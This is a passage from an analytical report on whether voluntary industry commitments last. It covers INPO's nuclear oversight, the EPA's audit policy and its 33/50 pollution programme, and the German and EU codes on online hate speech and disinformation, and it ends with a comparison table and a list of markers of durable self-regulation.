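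INPO also depends on the companies it judges, whose chief executives dominate its board and whose fees paid for its $99 million budget in 2010. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has questioned whether this makes INPO less impartial and has accused it of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. In about 2010, 80% to 90% of sites received one of the top two grades, which could mean that most plants were excellent or that the inspectors were generous. Pate's letter is evidence that INPO could be severe with a member, but only in a case that had already become a scandal.

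Few other industries could easily copy the arrangement. INPO began with a small number of companies that ran similar machines at fixed sites and mostly sold power at regulated prices, so they lost few customers by helping another utility. The companies also knew that one accident could ruin them all. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that oil companies were more numerous and varied, kept more of their technology secret, and worried that cooperation might break competition law. Their trade association wrote safety standards while lobbying against regulation, and one industry representative said those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission therefore wanted any oil-industry version of INPO to be independent of that association.

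Competition may matter less once such a body is established. INPO kept all its members after market reform made many of them compete.

### New reactor companies

INPO now has to attract companies that never experienced Three Mile Island. In April, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully, partly because INPO had developed its methods around much larger reactors. Many of these companies are years from selling power, but others are moving fast. *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (POWER Magazine, 2026) reports that five reactor designs achieved a sustained chain reaction between June and early November.

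The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, may be weakening at the same time. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) summarises a February roundtable, which concluded that developments over the previous year had challenged the agency's independence. The NRC also plans fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than the NRC's own, and has justified many of the agency's planned changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees is right, that culture depends partly on the NRC's oversight.

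## US factories that promised to cut pollution or audit themselves

Rees argued that self-regulation survives only with a regulator in the background. The US nuclear industry is a poor test of this, because every utility joined the same body and answered to the same agency. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began two programmes that allow better comparisons. In each, many factories made the same promise, but some faced more inspections or a more direct threat than others.

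### A lower penalty for confessing

Under its *audit policy*, published in December 1995, the EPA reduces fines for companies that find their own violations of environmental law, report them promptly, correct them, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. It drops the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness if the company found the violation through regular auditing, and cuts that part by 75% if the company found it by chance. The EPA can always collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

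To limit abuse, the policy excludes violations that an inspector has already discovered, repeated violations, and violations that cause serious harm. But a plant could still report a missing form, accept the lower fine and never audit itself properly again, which would be symbolic adoption.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which plants kept their promises to police themselves, and under what conditions. Their sample was US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003. They treated a plant's promise as a symbol, then checked whether its compliance practices and results improved afterwards.

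Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Suppose that proper auditing costs a plant $200,000 a year, and that a plant that neglects it has an even chance of a $500,000 fine if inspectors visit every year. Neglect then costs $250,000 on average, so auditing is cheaper. Without inspections, neglect costs nothing. Competitors matter because a plant that pays for auditing is at a disadvantage if its rivals can safely skip it. (The figures are invented.)

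An explicit threat of sanctions at the time of the promise had the opposite effect: plants that committed themselves without one were more likely to follow through. A plant can escape a threat such as "audit yourself or we will inspect you" by signing, so the threat gives it no further reason to carry out the audits. Short and Toffel also argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine managers' own sense that they ought to comply. Managers who sign under duress may see keeping the promise as the regulator's concern rather than their own.

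Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep the promise. They may have lacked competent staff or managers who cared. Either way, self-regulation worked worst at the plants that most needed to improve. Similarly, in the nuclear industry, INPO's private warnings to Peach Bottom achieved little until the government closed the plant.

Short and Toffel did not assign inspections or threats at random. Regulators tend to watch troubled plants and are more likely to threaten companies they already suspect. The plants that signed under threat may have been worse in ways their past records don't show, and might have broken the promise even without the threat. The surveillance result is harder to explain this way, because frequent inspections of troubled plants should turn up more violations and make closely watched plants look worse. However, inspectors may also have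 taught plants how to comply.

The result may not apply to preemptive commitments. The audit policy asked companies to obey existing laws, which inspectors could enforce. A preemptive commitment usually covers conduct that no law requires, so there may be no inspector to check it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

### Cutting 17 chemicals by half

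Through its 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, the EPA asked companies to cut pollution by more than the law required. The programme aimed to reduce national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. These outcome standards applied only to the national total, and each company could choose how much to cut and how.

EPA first wrote to the largest polluters. In an early progress report, it said that 236 of the first 600 companies invited had made clear commitments, with promised cuts averaging 50%. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies. Only 1,294 accepted, about one in eight, but they produced 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

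Companies that joined had to file a plan, and more than 82% included specific targets. They received technical advice and a certificate. The EPA could not penalise them for missing their targets or dropping out. Publicity was probably a weak incentive, because a researcher needed some effort to find out who had joined.

Innes and Sam looked for other motives in data on 325 companies. Companies that had faced an enforcement action for air pollution in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, and companies with more past inspections were also more likely to join. Companies in states with more Sierra Club members joined more often too, which fits the idea that companies wanted to prevent new laws. Selling directly to consumers made no clear difference, so "green" marketing doesn't seem to have been a major reason.

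### Why evaluations of 33/50 disagree

The EPA declared the programme a success. Innes and Sam cite EPA figures showing that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by more than 52% from 1990 to 1996, while releases of other chemicals in the same public register fell by 25.3%. Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3%, and non-participants cut theirs by 42.9%.

Much of the progress had causes other than the programme. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that 40% of the reductions since 1988 happened before the programme began. Companies that never joined accounted for 26%. Participants' cuts after the launch made up between 34% and 60% of the total, depending on how much those two groups overlap, and some of those cuts would have happened anyway.

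*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) lists several reasons why releases of the programme's 17 chemicals might have fallen without it. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86%, against 40% for the other 15. A 1990 law had also given companies reason to expect limits on hazardous air pollutants, a category that included the programme's chemicals. Finally, companies had been publicly reporting their releases since the late 1980s, and bad publicity may have started a decline that continued during the programme, which a study would wrongly credit to the programme if it ignored the earlier trend.

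Khanna and Damon (1999) found that joining the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme significantly reduced toxic releases in the chemical industry between 1989 and 1993. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) covered more industries, from 1991 to 1995. Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears after accounting for general time trends and for cuts that companies had made before the programme.

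Time trends can't be the whole explanation, because Innes and Sam also allowed for them and found a large effect. From data on 319 manufacturing companies, they estimated that joining cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their average 1990 level. Unlike the other two studies, theirs estimated the effect separately for each year, and 70% to 85% of it came in 1992, the first full year.

Innes and Sam found little sign that companies joined simply to get credit for earlier cuts. Between 1988 and 1990, participants in their sample had cut releases by 18.5%, and non-participants by 35.5%.

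The choice of sample also matters. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report how much releases fell between 1991 and 1995 in four groups:

| Group compared | Participants' cut | Non-participants' cut |
|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly traded companies | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All 7,430 companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 plants owned by participating public companies | 46.3% | 42.8% |
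| 8,583 eligible plants, whoever owned them | 50.9% | 38.6% |

Participants did slightly worse than non-participants among publicly traded companies, but clearly better among all companies. These raw figures don't correct for self-selection.

Vidovic and Khanna focused on the third group. A company counted as a participant even if none of its plants had made its own promise. Only 126 of the 2,034 plants had made one. In most of their models, those 126 plants did not cut releases significantly more than the others. They did find a significant reduction in one model, which also accounted for government inspections.

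Their comparison is better suited to testing whether a plant's own promise mattered than to judging the whole programme. The plants that made no promise belonged to companies that had made one, and head office may have told them to cut pollution too. If so, the comparison would miss a benefit shared by both groups. Vidovic and Khanna partly answered this objection by testing the fourth group, which included plants owned by companies outside the programme, and again found no significant effect.

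Bi and Khanna reached the opposite conclusion from 12,463 plants. They estimated that releases fell at an annual rate 35% higher at participating plants than at others, and that the programme also reduced releases of the 15 chemicals that the ozone treaty did not cover. But only plants that joined in 1991 made significantly larger cuts. When Vidovic and Khanna applied a similar method to their own data, they found weak evidence that participation had increased releases.

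The results depend so heavily on the sample and method that nobody can put a reliable figure on the programme's effect. Innes and Sam, like Bi and Khanna, found that the benefit came early, in the first year or among the first companies to join. The programme may have persuaded some large polluters to make cuts sooner than they had planned. But the first companies invited also had the most to fear from publicity and new air-pollution rules, and those pressures could have produced the same pattern.

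### What companies got for joining

The EPA called participation in the programme "enforcement neutral" and said that companies outside it would get no special scrutiny. Innes and Sam tested this claim using data on inspections and enforcement actions at 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995.

Inspections changed little in 1992, but participants received significantly fewer from 1993. By 1995, joining was associated with 37% fewer inspections at a plant and a 44% lower chance of an enforcement action, such as a violation notice or a lawsuit. Innes and Sam allowed for differences in recent releases, since cleaner plants may need less attention. They conclude that regulators implicitly rewarded companies for joining, and that the prospect of this reward attracted the companies with the most to gain.

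Innes and Sam consider it a sensible bargain for companies to invest in cleaner methods and for the government to save money by inspecting them less. That is reasonable if a company has already installed the equipment. But if it has only promised to improve, fewer inspections remove the pressure that led plants to keep such promises in Short and Toffel's study.

In 33/50, most of the estimated gain came before inspections fell, and participants made little further progress relative to other companies afterwards. Companies may have relaxed once they were under less scrutiny, but the same pattern would appear if they had made the cheapest cuts first or hurried to meet the 1992 target. The gains had not reversed by 1995, so there is no sign that companies returned to their old levels of pollution as soon as inspections fell.

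### After the programme ended

The EPA ended 33/50 in 1995, so researchers could study whether companies kept up the work without the programme. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, followed about 12,000 plants until 2013 and distinguished between preventing waste and dealing with it afterwards. Eaton, a manufacturer, prevented waste by replacing a toxic solvent it used to clean metal parts. A plant that keeps using the solvent can deal with the waste afterwards by recycling it, burning it for energy or treating it so that it doesn't escape.

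While the programme ran, participants were more likely than other companies both to prevent pollution and to recycle, recover or treat waste. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* likewise found that they were 38% more likely to adopt preventive practices. After 1995, their lead in prevention disappeared. They were generally still more likely to recycle, recover or treat waste, with a shift towards treatment, the option the EPA liked least.

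This fits the idea that equipment lasts longer than good intentions, but the figures show only that participants stopped making extra efforts at prevention, not that they undid earlier ones. McGuire and colleagues recorded whether a plant reported each kind of activity in a given year. A plant that replaced a solvent in 1993 might therefore have had nothing new to report in 1997, even though it had never gone back to the old one.

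Evidence on pollution after 1995 is mixed. A later study by Bi and Khanna, which McGuire and colleagues cite, found no effect on releases in the first two years after the programme ended. But Bi and Khanna also describe an analysis by Sam and Innes, which found that participants still had lower releases from 1996 to 1998.

### A single threat and continuing inspection

Both programmes suggest that fear of the regulator is better at getting companies to sign up than at getting them to follow through. In 33/50, companies with a history of enforcement were more likely to join, but the estimated benefit came mostly in the first year. Under the audit policy, companies were less likely to keep promises made under an explicit threat, and more likely to keep them under continued surveillance. The evidence from the audit policy is more direct, because Short and Toffel compared explicit threats and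 surveillance within one programme.

The distinction may also explain why shops kept refusing to sell violent games to teenagers after California's sales ban failed. The FTC was still testing the shops, and repeated tests give a company a reason to comply each year, while the threat of a law only gives it a reason to satisfy legislators until they lose interest.

Neither EPA programme shows what happens when nobody outside a company can check its conduct. Even after 33/50 ended, large plants had to report their toxic releases every year, and anyone could look up the reports.

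## Online platforms and their codes on hate speech and disinformation

No public register lists the illegal posts that social networks leave online, so outsiders have to find some, report them and record how the networks respond. In Germany, a publicly funded test of this kind found that companies were not keeping a promise, and the government cited the results when it proposed a law. The EU adopted the same method for its code on hate speech. Its disinformation code has no comparable test, and companies dropped many of their promises under it months before auditors were due to start checking them.

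### Germany's path from a promise to a law

In September 2015, after a rise in racist and xenophobic posts, German justice minister Heiko Maas and Facebook agreed to form a task force of internet companies and civil society groups (Task Force against illegal online hate speech, *Together against Hate Speech*, 2015). That December, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to remove illegal posts within 24 hours. Specialist teams would judge complaints by German law, no longer only by each network's terms of use (AFP, *Germany says internet giants to crack down on hate speech*, 2015).

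The German government paid jugendschutz.net, an organisation that monitors online content, to check how platforms responded to reports of illegal posts. Its staff searched by hand for posts that broke German laws against incitement to hatred, Holocaust denial and the symbols of banned organisations. They first reported each post as ordinary users, from an account with no visible link to their employer. If the post was still up a week later, they reported it again under the organisation's name. If that also failed, they e-mailed the company.

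*Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017) gives the results of a test of whether the three networks delete illegal hate posts. The testers ran it in the summer of 2016 and again in early 2017, when they reported 180 illegal posts on each network.

| Share of illegal posts removed | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, after an ordinary user's report | 46% | 10% | 1% |
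| 2017, after an ordinary user's report | 39% | 90% | 1% |
| 2017, after all reports and e-mails | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that the companies could recognise illegal posts when an organisation they knew asked them to look. Ordinary users got much less help from Facebook and almost none from Twitter.

Between the two tests, in November 2016, Maas warned the companies that the checks would continue until March and that they faced legal measures if they did not improve, according to the news report *Germany* (2016). In March 2017 the German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) cited the 90%, 39% and 1% figures as evidence that voluntary measures were inadequate. The draft required networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts within seven days,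 and to publish regular reports on complaints. Parliament passed a weaker version, the Network Enforcement Act, that June. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €50 million, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (2018).

The test was one of several causes. The ministry also cited false news during the 2016 US election campaign, and HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes a heated public debate that the task force had failed to calm. But without the test, the ministry would have had to argue from anecdotes, and companies could have answered with their own figures. The promise also named a deadline and a legal standard, which made it possible to check whether the companies had kept it.

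The law covered every social network with at least two million users in Germany, so YouTube, which had improved and kept its promise, got the same rules as the two companies that had not kept theirs. The chemical industry had the same problem when careful firms had to help pay for other firms' toxic waste.

### How the EU tests its hate speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that broke the law. Eight more services joined over the next six years.

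Michalon (2025) explains in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* how the Commission then added a regular test closely resembling Germany's. In each round, civil society groups spend about six weeks reporting posts they consider illegal in their own countries. They report first as ordinary users and then, if nothing happens, through a channel for *trusted flaggers*, organisations whose reports a platform has agreed to prioritise. The number of groups grew from 12 in the first round to 36 in the seventh.

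Results improved quickly at first. Facebook removed 28.3% of the reported posts in late 2016 and 87.6% three years later. This improvement can't all be attributed to the code, because Germany introduced its law in between and there was no comparison group. After that, the averages for all platforms fell. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020), its *Factsheet* (2021) and its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) gives the Commission's results for the latest round.

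| When the test ran | Posts reported | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| March–April 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| March–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| November–December 2025 | 3,356 | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The Commission usually calls the first row its 2020 result, after the year of publication, but the groups finished that test before the pandemic.

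### Why the results got worse

A change in the sample explains some of the fall in removals. The share of reports that the groups sent through trusted channels fell from 42% in 2019 to 29% in 2021 and 24% in 2022. Platforms remove more of what trusted flaggers report, and in 2021 the gap was 13.5 percentage points. With that gap, the shift from 2019 to 2021 would have lowered the overall removal rate by about two points, out of a total fall of 8.5.

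The share of trusted reports in the sample fell by 18.5 points between 2019 and 2022, but this can't fully explain the slower reviews. Even if platforms had always reviewed every trusted report within a day and no others, the share of all reports reviewed within a day would have fallen by only 18.5 points, and it fell by 26. The mix of platforms doesn't explain the slowdown either, since every platform except TikTok was slower in 2022 than in 2021.

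Staff cuts came too late to explain the results up to 2022, because that year's test ended in May, months before the mass layoffs at Twitter and at Meta, Facebook's owner. The cuts may have affected what followed. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), to which many of the testing groups belong, later asked Facebook to re-review some posts. According to INACH's *Fact sheet No. 7*, Facebook did not, citing a "reduced number of staff".

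Fading attention is harder to assess, but platforms do seem to perform better when they know they are being tested. The Commission tells them roughly when each test will happen, and one participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during those weeks. Between 2019 and 2020, a group of testers ran two extra rounds that companies were less likely to know about. With few exceptions, platforms removed a smaller share of posts within 24 hours than in the official tests. In 2020, in answers republished by EUbusiness, the Commission acknowledged that removal rates at some companies were "slightly to significantly" lower outside the official testing period.

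This suggests that the official figures overstate ordinary performance, but it doesn't explain why they fell, since companies knew about the 2022 test too. They may have cared less about its results, perhaps because a law was on its way. The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms across the EU, two years before it entered into force in November 2022. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report from the committee's Republican majority in the US Congress, states that senior Commission officials had told platforms the EU's codes were meant to "fill [the] regulatory gap" until binding rules arrived. A company that believed this would not expect to prevent the law by doing well under the code. If companies comply with codes in order to prevent laws, it would then have less reason to spend money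 on compliance.

The timing fits, but a coming law can also encourage companies to prepare. INACH's *Fact sheet No. 10* names the DSA as the likely reason X, formerly Twitter, later got better at handling hate speech. Between 2021 and 2022, YouTube's removal rate rose from 58.8% to 90.4% while TikTok's fell from 80.1% to 60.2%, so a cause that affected every company alike can't explain both changes.

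The code's low target may also have mattered. Companies had promised only to review a majority of reports within 24 hours, and in 2022 all of them still did. A platform that reviews 90% in that time could drop to just over 50% without breaking its promise.

### The 2025 test

The Commission ran no official tests in 2023 or 2024, while it and the companies were revising the code to fit the DSA. Instead, it paid INACH to organise unofficial ones. One participant told Michalon that the Commission did not want to put "extra pressure" on companies during the negotiations. As a result, the code went more than three years without an official test, its main check.

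Twelve services signed the revised version, which became part of the DSA's framework in January 2025. They promised to review at least half of the testers' reports within 24 hours and, according to the European Commission (2025), to make "best efforts" to review two-thirds. The 57.7% result is above the promised half but short of two-thirds.

The European Commission warns in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that the 2025 results should not be compared with earlier ones because the method changed so much. The press presented the 2025 figures as a further decline, and *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes a slight fall in removals and fewer swift removals since 2022. All the platforms tested except X disputed a significant share of cases or classed them as errors, often because the testers had used the wrong reporting channel. Only 241 of the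 362 reports TikTok received counted as valid.

The measured removal rate depends on which cases are chosen. The Commission found that TikTok removed 67.7% of the posts reported through ordinary channels, while INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 61.6%. Removal rates also vary over short periods. In Spain, the government's monitoring body found that platforms removed 56% of reported content in April 2026 and 65% in May, according to Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content* (2026). A three-point fall between 2022 and 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of decline even if the methods had matched.

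Platforms differ widely in how quickly they assess reports. INACH found that Instagram assessed 82% of reports within 24 hours, TikTok 77%, Facebook 72%, X 55% and YouTube 20%. It judged the overall results considerably better than a year earlier.

Fast review doesn't guarantee removal. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarises tests by the Slovak group digiQ, in which TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess a report but left nearly 80% of the reported content up. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports from ordinary users. Platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content that expert organisations reported through special channels. Experts' reports still worked much better than ordinary users' reports, as they had in the German test nearly ten years earlier.

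### Whether platforms removed the right posts

These tests don't measure how often platforms delete legal posts. The groups report only posts they consider illegal, so a platform that deleted every post anyone complained about would get a perfect score. No court rules on whether the posts are illegal. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the groups on 15.5% of the reports it received, and YouTube on 3%.

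Critics of the German law feared "overblocking", in which companies delete legal posts to avoid fines. A company could be fined for failing to deal with illegal posts but not for deleting legal ones. The draft required the authorities to get a court's decision before fining a company for leaving up a post that the authorities considered illegal. This protected companies from officials' mistakes, but it did not help users whose legal posts had already been deleted.

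The first reports under the law do not suggest that companies deleted posts indiscriminately. According to the trade publication Digiday, Twitter removed or blocked 11% of the posts that drew complaints, Facebook 21% and YouTube 27%. These rates are far below those in the EU tests, probably because ordinary users complain about many posts that are merely offensive, while the testers choose posts they believe are illegal. But the reports don't show whether the removed posts were illegal.

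A second objection concerns how the rules came about. The House Judiciary Committee regards the codes as part of a European campaign of censorship that also affects Americans. The committee's language is partisan, but it shares TechFreedom's concern about officials who use the threat of a law to bypass the legislature. The objection is weaker for the hate speech code, because it covers only posts that national criminal law already forbids, but companies still decide which posts are illegal, under time pressure and usually without a judge.

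Some platforms hide a post only in the country where it is illegal, which limits the effect on speech. INACH reports that X does this most often, and criticises the practice as less transparent and less effective than removal. However, a post that is a crime in Germany may be legal elsewhere, and hiding it only in Germany restricts no more speech than German law requires.

The DSA also created a way to challenge a platform's decisions outside the courts. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) reports that one of the new dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has found that platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate speech policies. The centre hears only the disputes that users bring, so its cases don't measure how often platforms get ordinary decisions wrong.

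### The disinformation code

The free-expression objection is stronger for disinformation, because most false statements are legal. The EU's code therefore relies mainly on measures other than deletion, such as labelling false claims, cutting off their advertising revenue and giving researchers access to data. Companies first signed it in 2018. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) recounts that reviewers found that version vague, with no measurable objectives and no independent check on companies' claims.

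A revised code in 2022 set out 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Each company chose which measures to adopt and reported on them every six months. This made each company's promises easier to see, but the companies still wrote their own reports.

Mündges, Park and other researchers graded the first reports, a total of 859 pages that five companies published in early 2023. They scored each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The average was 1.9, and only Google scored above 2. For 64% of the measures that required figures, the reports left out at least some of them. When asked how it helped users think critically about what they read, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time.

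Twitter got the lowest possible score on every measure. Its report had many empty sections, and much of the rest appeared to come straight from its website. Twitter withdrew from the code in May 2023, about seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. It had done so little under the code that leaving may not have changed its conduct much.

Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, reviewed four companies' reports for the first half of 2024 and checked some of their claims against outside sources. They rated each company's compliance with eight commitments. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft received a low rating on all eight, although its services carry different risks from those of TikTok or Facebook. Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts, many of whom criticised companies' initiatives as superficial or symbolic.

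Most of these ratings measure how well companies documented their work, and the expert survey measures opinion. Neither shows whether users saw less disinformation. A company could get a high rating for a media literacy campaign that had no effect on users. For hate speech, testers report a sample of posts and count how many are removed, but this test can't be used for disinformation because the disinformation code does not require platforms to remove it.

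### What companies dropped before the audits began

The DSA gave the disinformation code more legal weight without making it compulsory. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to society, including to elections, and take measures to reduce them. The Commission recognised the code as a benchmark for judging those measures. Since July 1, 2025, independent auditors have had to check each year whether the largest services keep the promises they made under the code.

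According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025), if auditors find a problem, the company has a month to act on their recommendations. A company may leave the code or adopt only part of it, but must then show that its alternatives work at least as well. Refusing to take part without a good explanation can count against it under the DSA.

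In January 2025, before the change took effect, the companies published new lists of the measures they would accept. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, compared these with the 2022 lists for 11 services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. It counted 132 possible measures, including four commitments that have no separate measures. The average service had accepted 76.8 of them in 2022 and kept 52.8, a fall of 31%.

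| Average number of measures adopted | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Helping researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Scrutiny of where adverts appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Helping users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Preventing manipulation of services | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |

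The overall figure understates the change because it includes three sections about administration, such as attending meetings and maintaining a website, which the last row combines. Without those sections, the average falls 44%, from 44.5 measures to 24.8. More than half of the remaining promises concern running the code.

LinkedIn, Bing and Microsoft's advertising service each dropped more than half of its measures, while Facebook dropped 14%. All 11 services withdrew from a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to data.

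Google said the fact-checking measures were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its search engine and YouTube, and that it had other tools. Microsoft said fact-checking was out of proportion to the risks on its services, but LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had rated its risk from election misinformation as high in a 2024 assessment. Google, Microsoft and TikTok argued that they no longer needed the measures on political advertising because they had banned it or were about to. This argument is reasonable for some of them, but a ban also has to be enforced, and Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during Romanian elections.

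TikTok kept some of its promises to fact-checkers on the condition that similar services did the same, evidently to prevent free riding. Meta kept most of its fact-checking promises but said it would reconsider them, after Mark Zuckerberg announced on January 7 that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

Democracy Reporting International has signed the code and wants it to succeed, so it is not a neutral observer. The count is still easy to check, because it comes from documents the companies published. A greater weakness is that the count gives every measure equal weight, whether the measure concerns a meeting or a large programme.

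A platform that drops a commitment doesn't always change its conduct. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members may lose money when platforms end fact-checking partnerships, argues in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. It found that YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking into its service. If so, the shorter list of commitments describes YouTube's conduct more accurately. But Google also removed a feature that had shown fact-checks in its search results, which changed what users saw.

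The prospect of audits is the most obvious explanation for the timing. The code was about to become enforceable, so companies had to reconsider their lists. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures, saying that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is more specific than the DSA itself and should therefore be easier to audit. However, a new US administration hostile to European platform rules took office that same month, and Zuckerberg's announcement suggests that politics mattered too, though the count doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

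The revised hate speech code offers a partial comparison. It entered the DSA's framework in the same week that the Commission published the shorter disinformation lists, in the same political climate, and it also brought annual audits for the largest services. Yet companies did not abandon it, and even X signed. One difference is that platforms already have legal duties to deal with illegal hate speech, so promising to review reports of it adds little to their obligations, while promising to pay fact-checkers adds much more. Companies had also spent more than a year negotiating the hate speech code, so they could remove anything they disliked before signing.

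In March 2026 the companies published their first disinformation reports since the code gained its new status, covering the second half of 2025. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the reports include data on platforms' policies and chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine. The companies write the reports themselves, and annual audits are supposed to test them. But auditors can test a company only against the commitments it hasn't dropped. They can't fault YouTube under the code for failing to work with fact-checkers, because YouTube no longer promises to. The Commission can still ask whether Google's alternatives work, since the DSA requires the company to reduce the risks even where it has made no commitment under the code.

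## What separated lasting measures from signals

Companies dropped almost a third of their promises under the EU's disinformation code shortly before auditors could check them. American shops were still refusing to sell some video games to teenagers a year after the Supreme Court ruled out a ban on such sales. The table compares these two measures with the others. It divides game ratings into three measures and Responsible Care into two, because the same organisation sometimes got different results from different promises. The cost entries are rough judgements, since few companies publish their compliance costs.

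| Measure | Threat | Standard | Who measured | Who could punish | Cost to firms | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age labels on console games | US ratings law | Outcome | Console makers, shops | Console makers, shops | Low | Labels became standard | Over 30 years |
| Refusing M-rated games to teenagers | US sales bans | Outcome | FTC | Nobody formally | Low | Sales to test shoppers fell from 85% to 13% | Held in 2012, no public test since |
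| Loot box labels | Laws in many countries | Outcome | An outside researcher | Rating boards, no known fine | Low, but may reduce spending | 29 of 100 sampled Google games had one | Unknown |
| Responsible Care: pollution | Stricter law after Bhopal | Input | Members, public register | Nobody in practice | High | No reduction due to membership | No effect to last |
| Responsible Care: accidents | Stricter law after Bhopal | Input | Members, accident records | Courts, insurers | Lower | Perhaps a third fewer | No effect found in a later study, to 2010 |
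| INPO | Stricter federal rules | Expert judgement | INPO's inspectors | Insurer, federal regulator | High, but small beside a lost reactor | Shutdowns fell almost 90%, cause unclear | Over 40 years |
| 33/50 | Air pollution rules | Outcome, for the whole country | Public register | Nobody | Each firm chose | Early cuts, size disputed | Lead in prevention gone after 1995 |
| EPA audit policy | Fines under existing law | Input | EPA | EPA | Moderate | Better where inspections were frequent | Depended on inspections |
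| German hate speech promise | National law | Outcome | Publicly funded testers | Nobody | Moderate | Platforms removed 90%, 39% and 1% | Law replaced it in 2017 |
| EU hate speech code | EU law | Outcome | Civil society groups | Nobody directly | Moderate | Facebook's removals rose from 28% to 88% | Fast reviews fell from 90% to 64% by 2022 |
| EU disinformation code | EU law | Mostly input | Companies, auditors from 2025 | EU, indirectly | Varied | Poorly documented | Services dropped 31% of measures |

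Only the age labels, the shop checks and INPO seem to have kept working for as long as anyone can tell. A *marker* is an observable feature of a commitment that, in past cases, went with real and lasting change. The comparison suggests seven markers, some with much better evidence than others. Calling a marker "necessary" means only that no measure in the table achieved lasting change without it.

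1. Someone outside the firm can observe the result and test it repeatedly: looks necessary.
2. Someone other than the members can impose a penalty: helps.
3. Pressure continues after the promise: looks necessary, and has the best evidence.
4. There are few firms, or a single gate through which products must pass: a gate helps, but small numbers alone don't.
5. Compliance costs little compared with the business at stake: helps.
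6. The wording is precise enough for a firm to break: helps, and is necessary unless expert inspectors can judge the work directly.
7. Firms keep the promise once it becomes enforceable: rests on one case.

### Testing and continuing pressure

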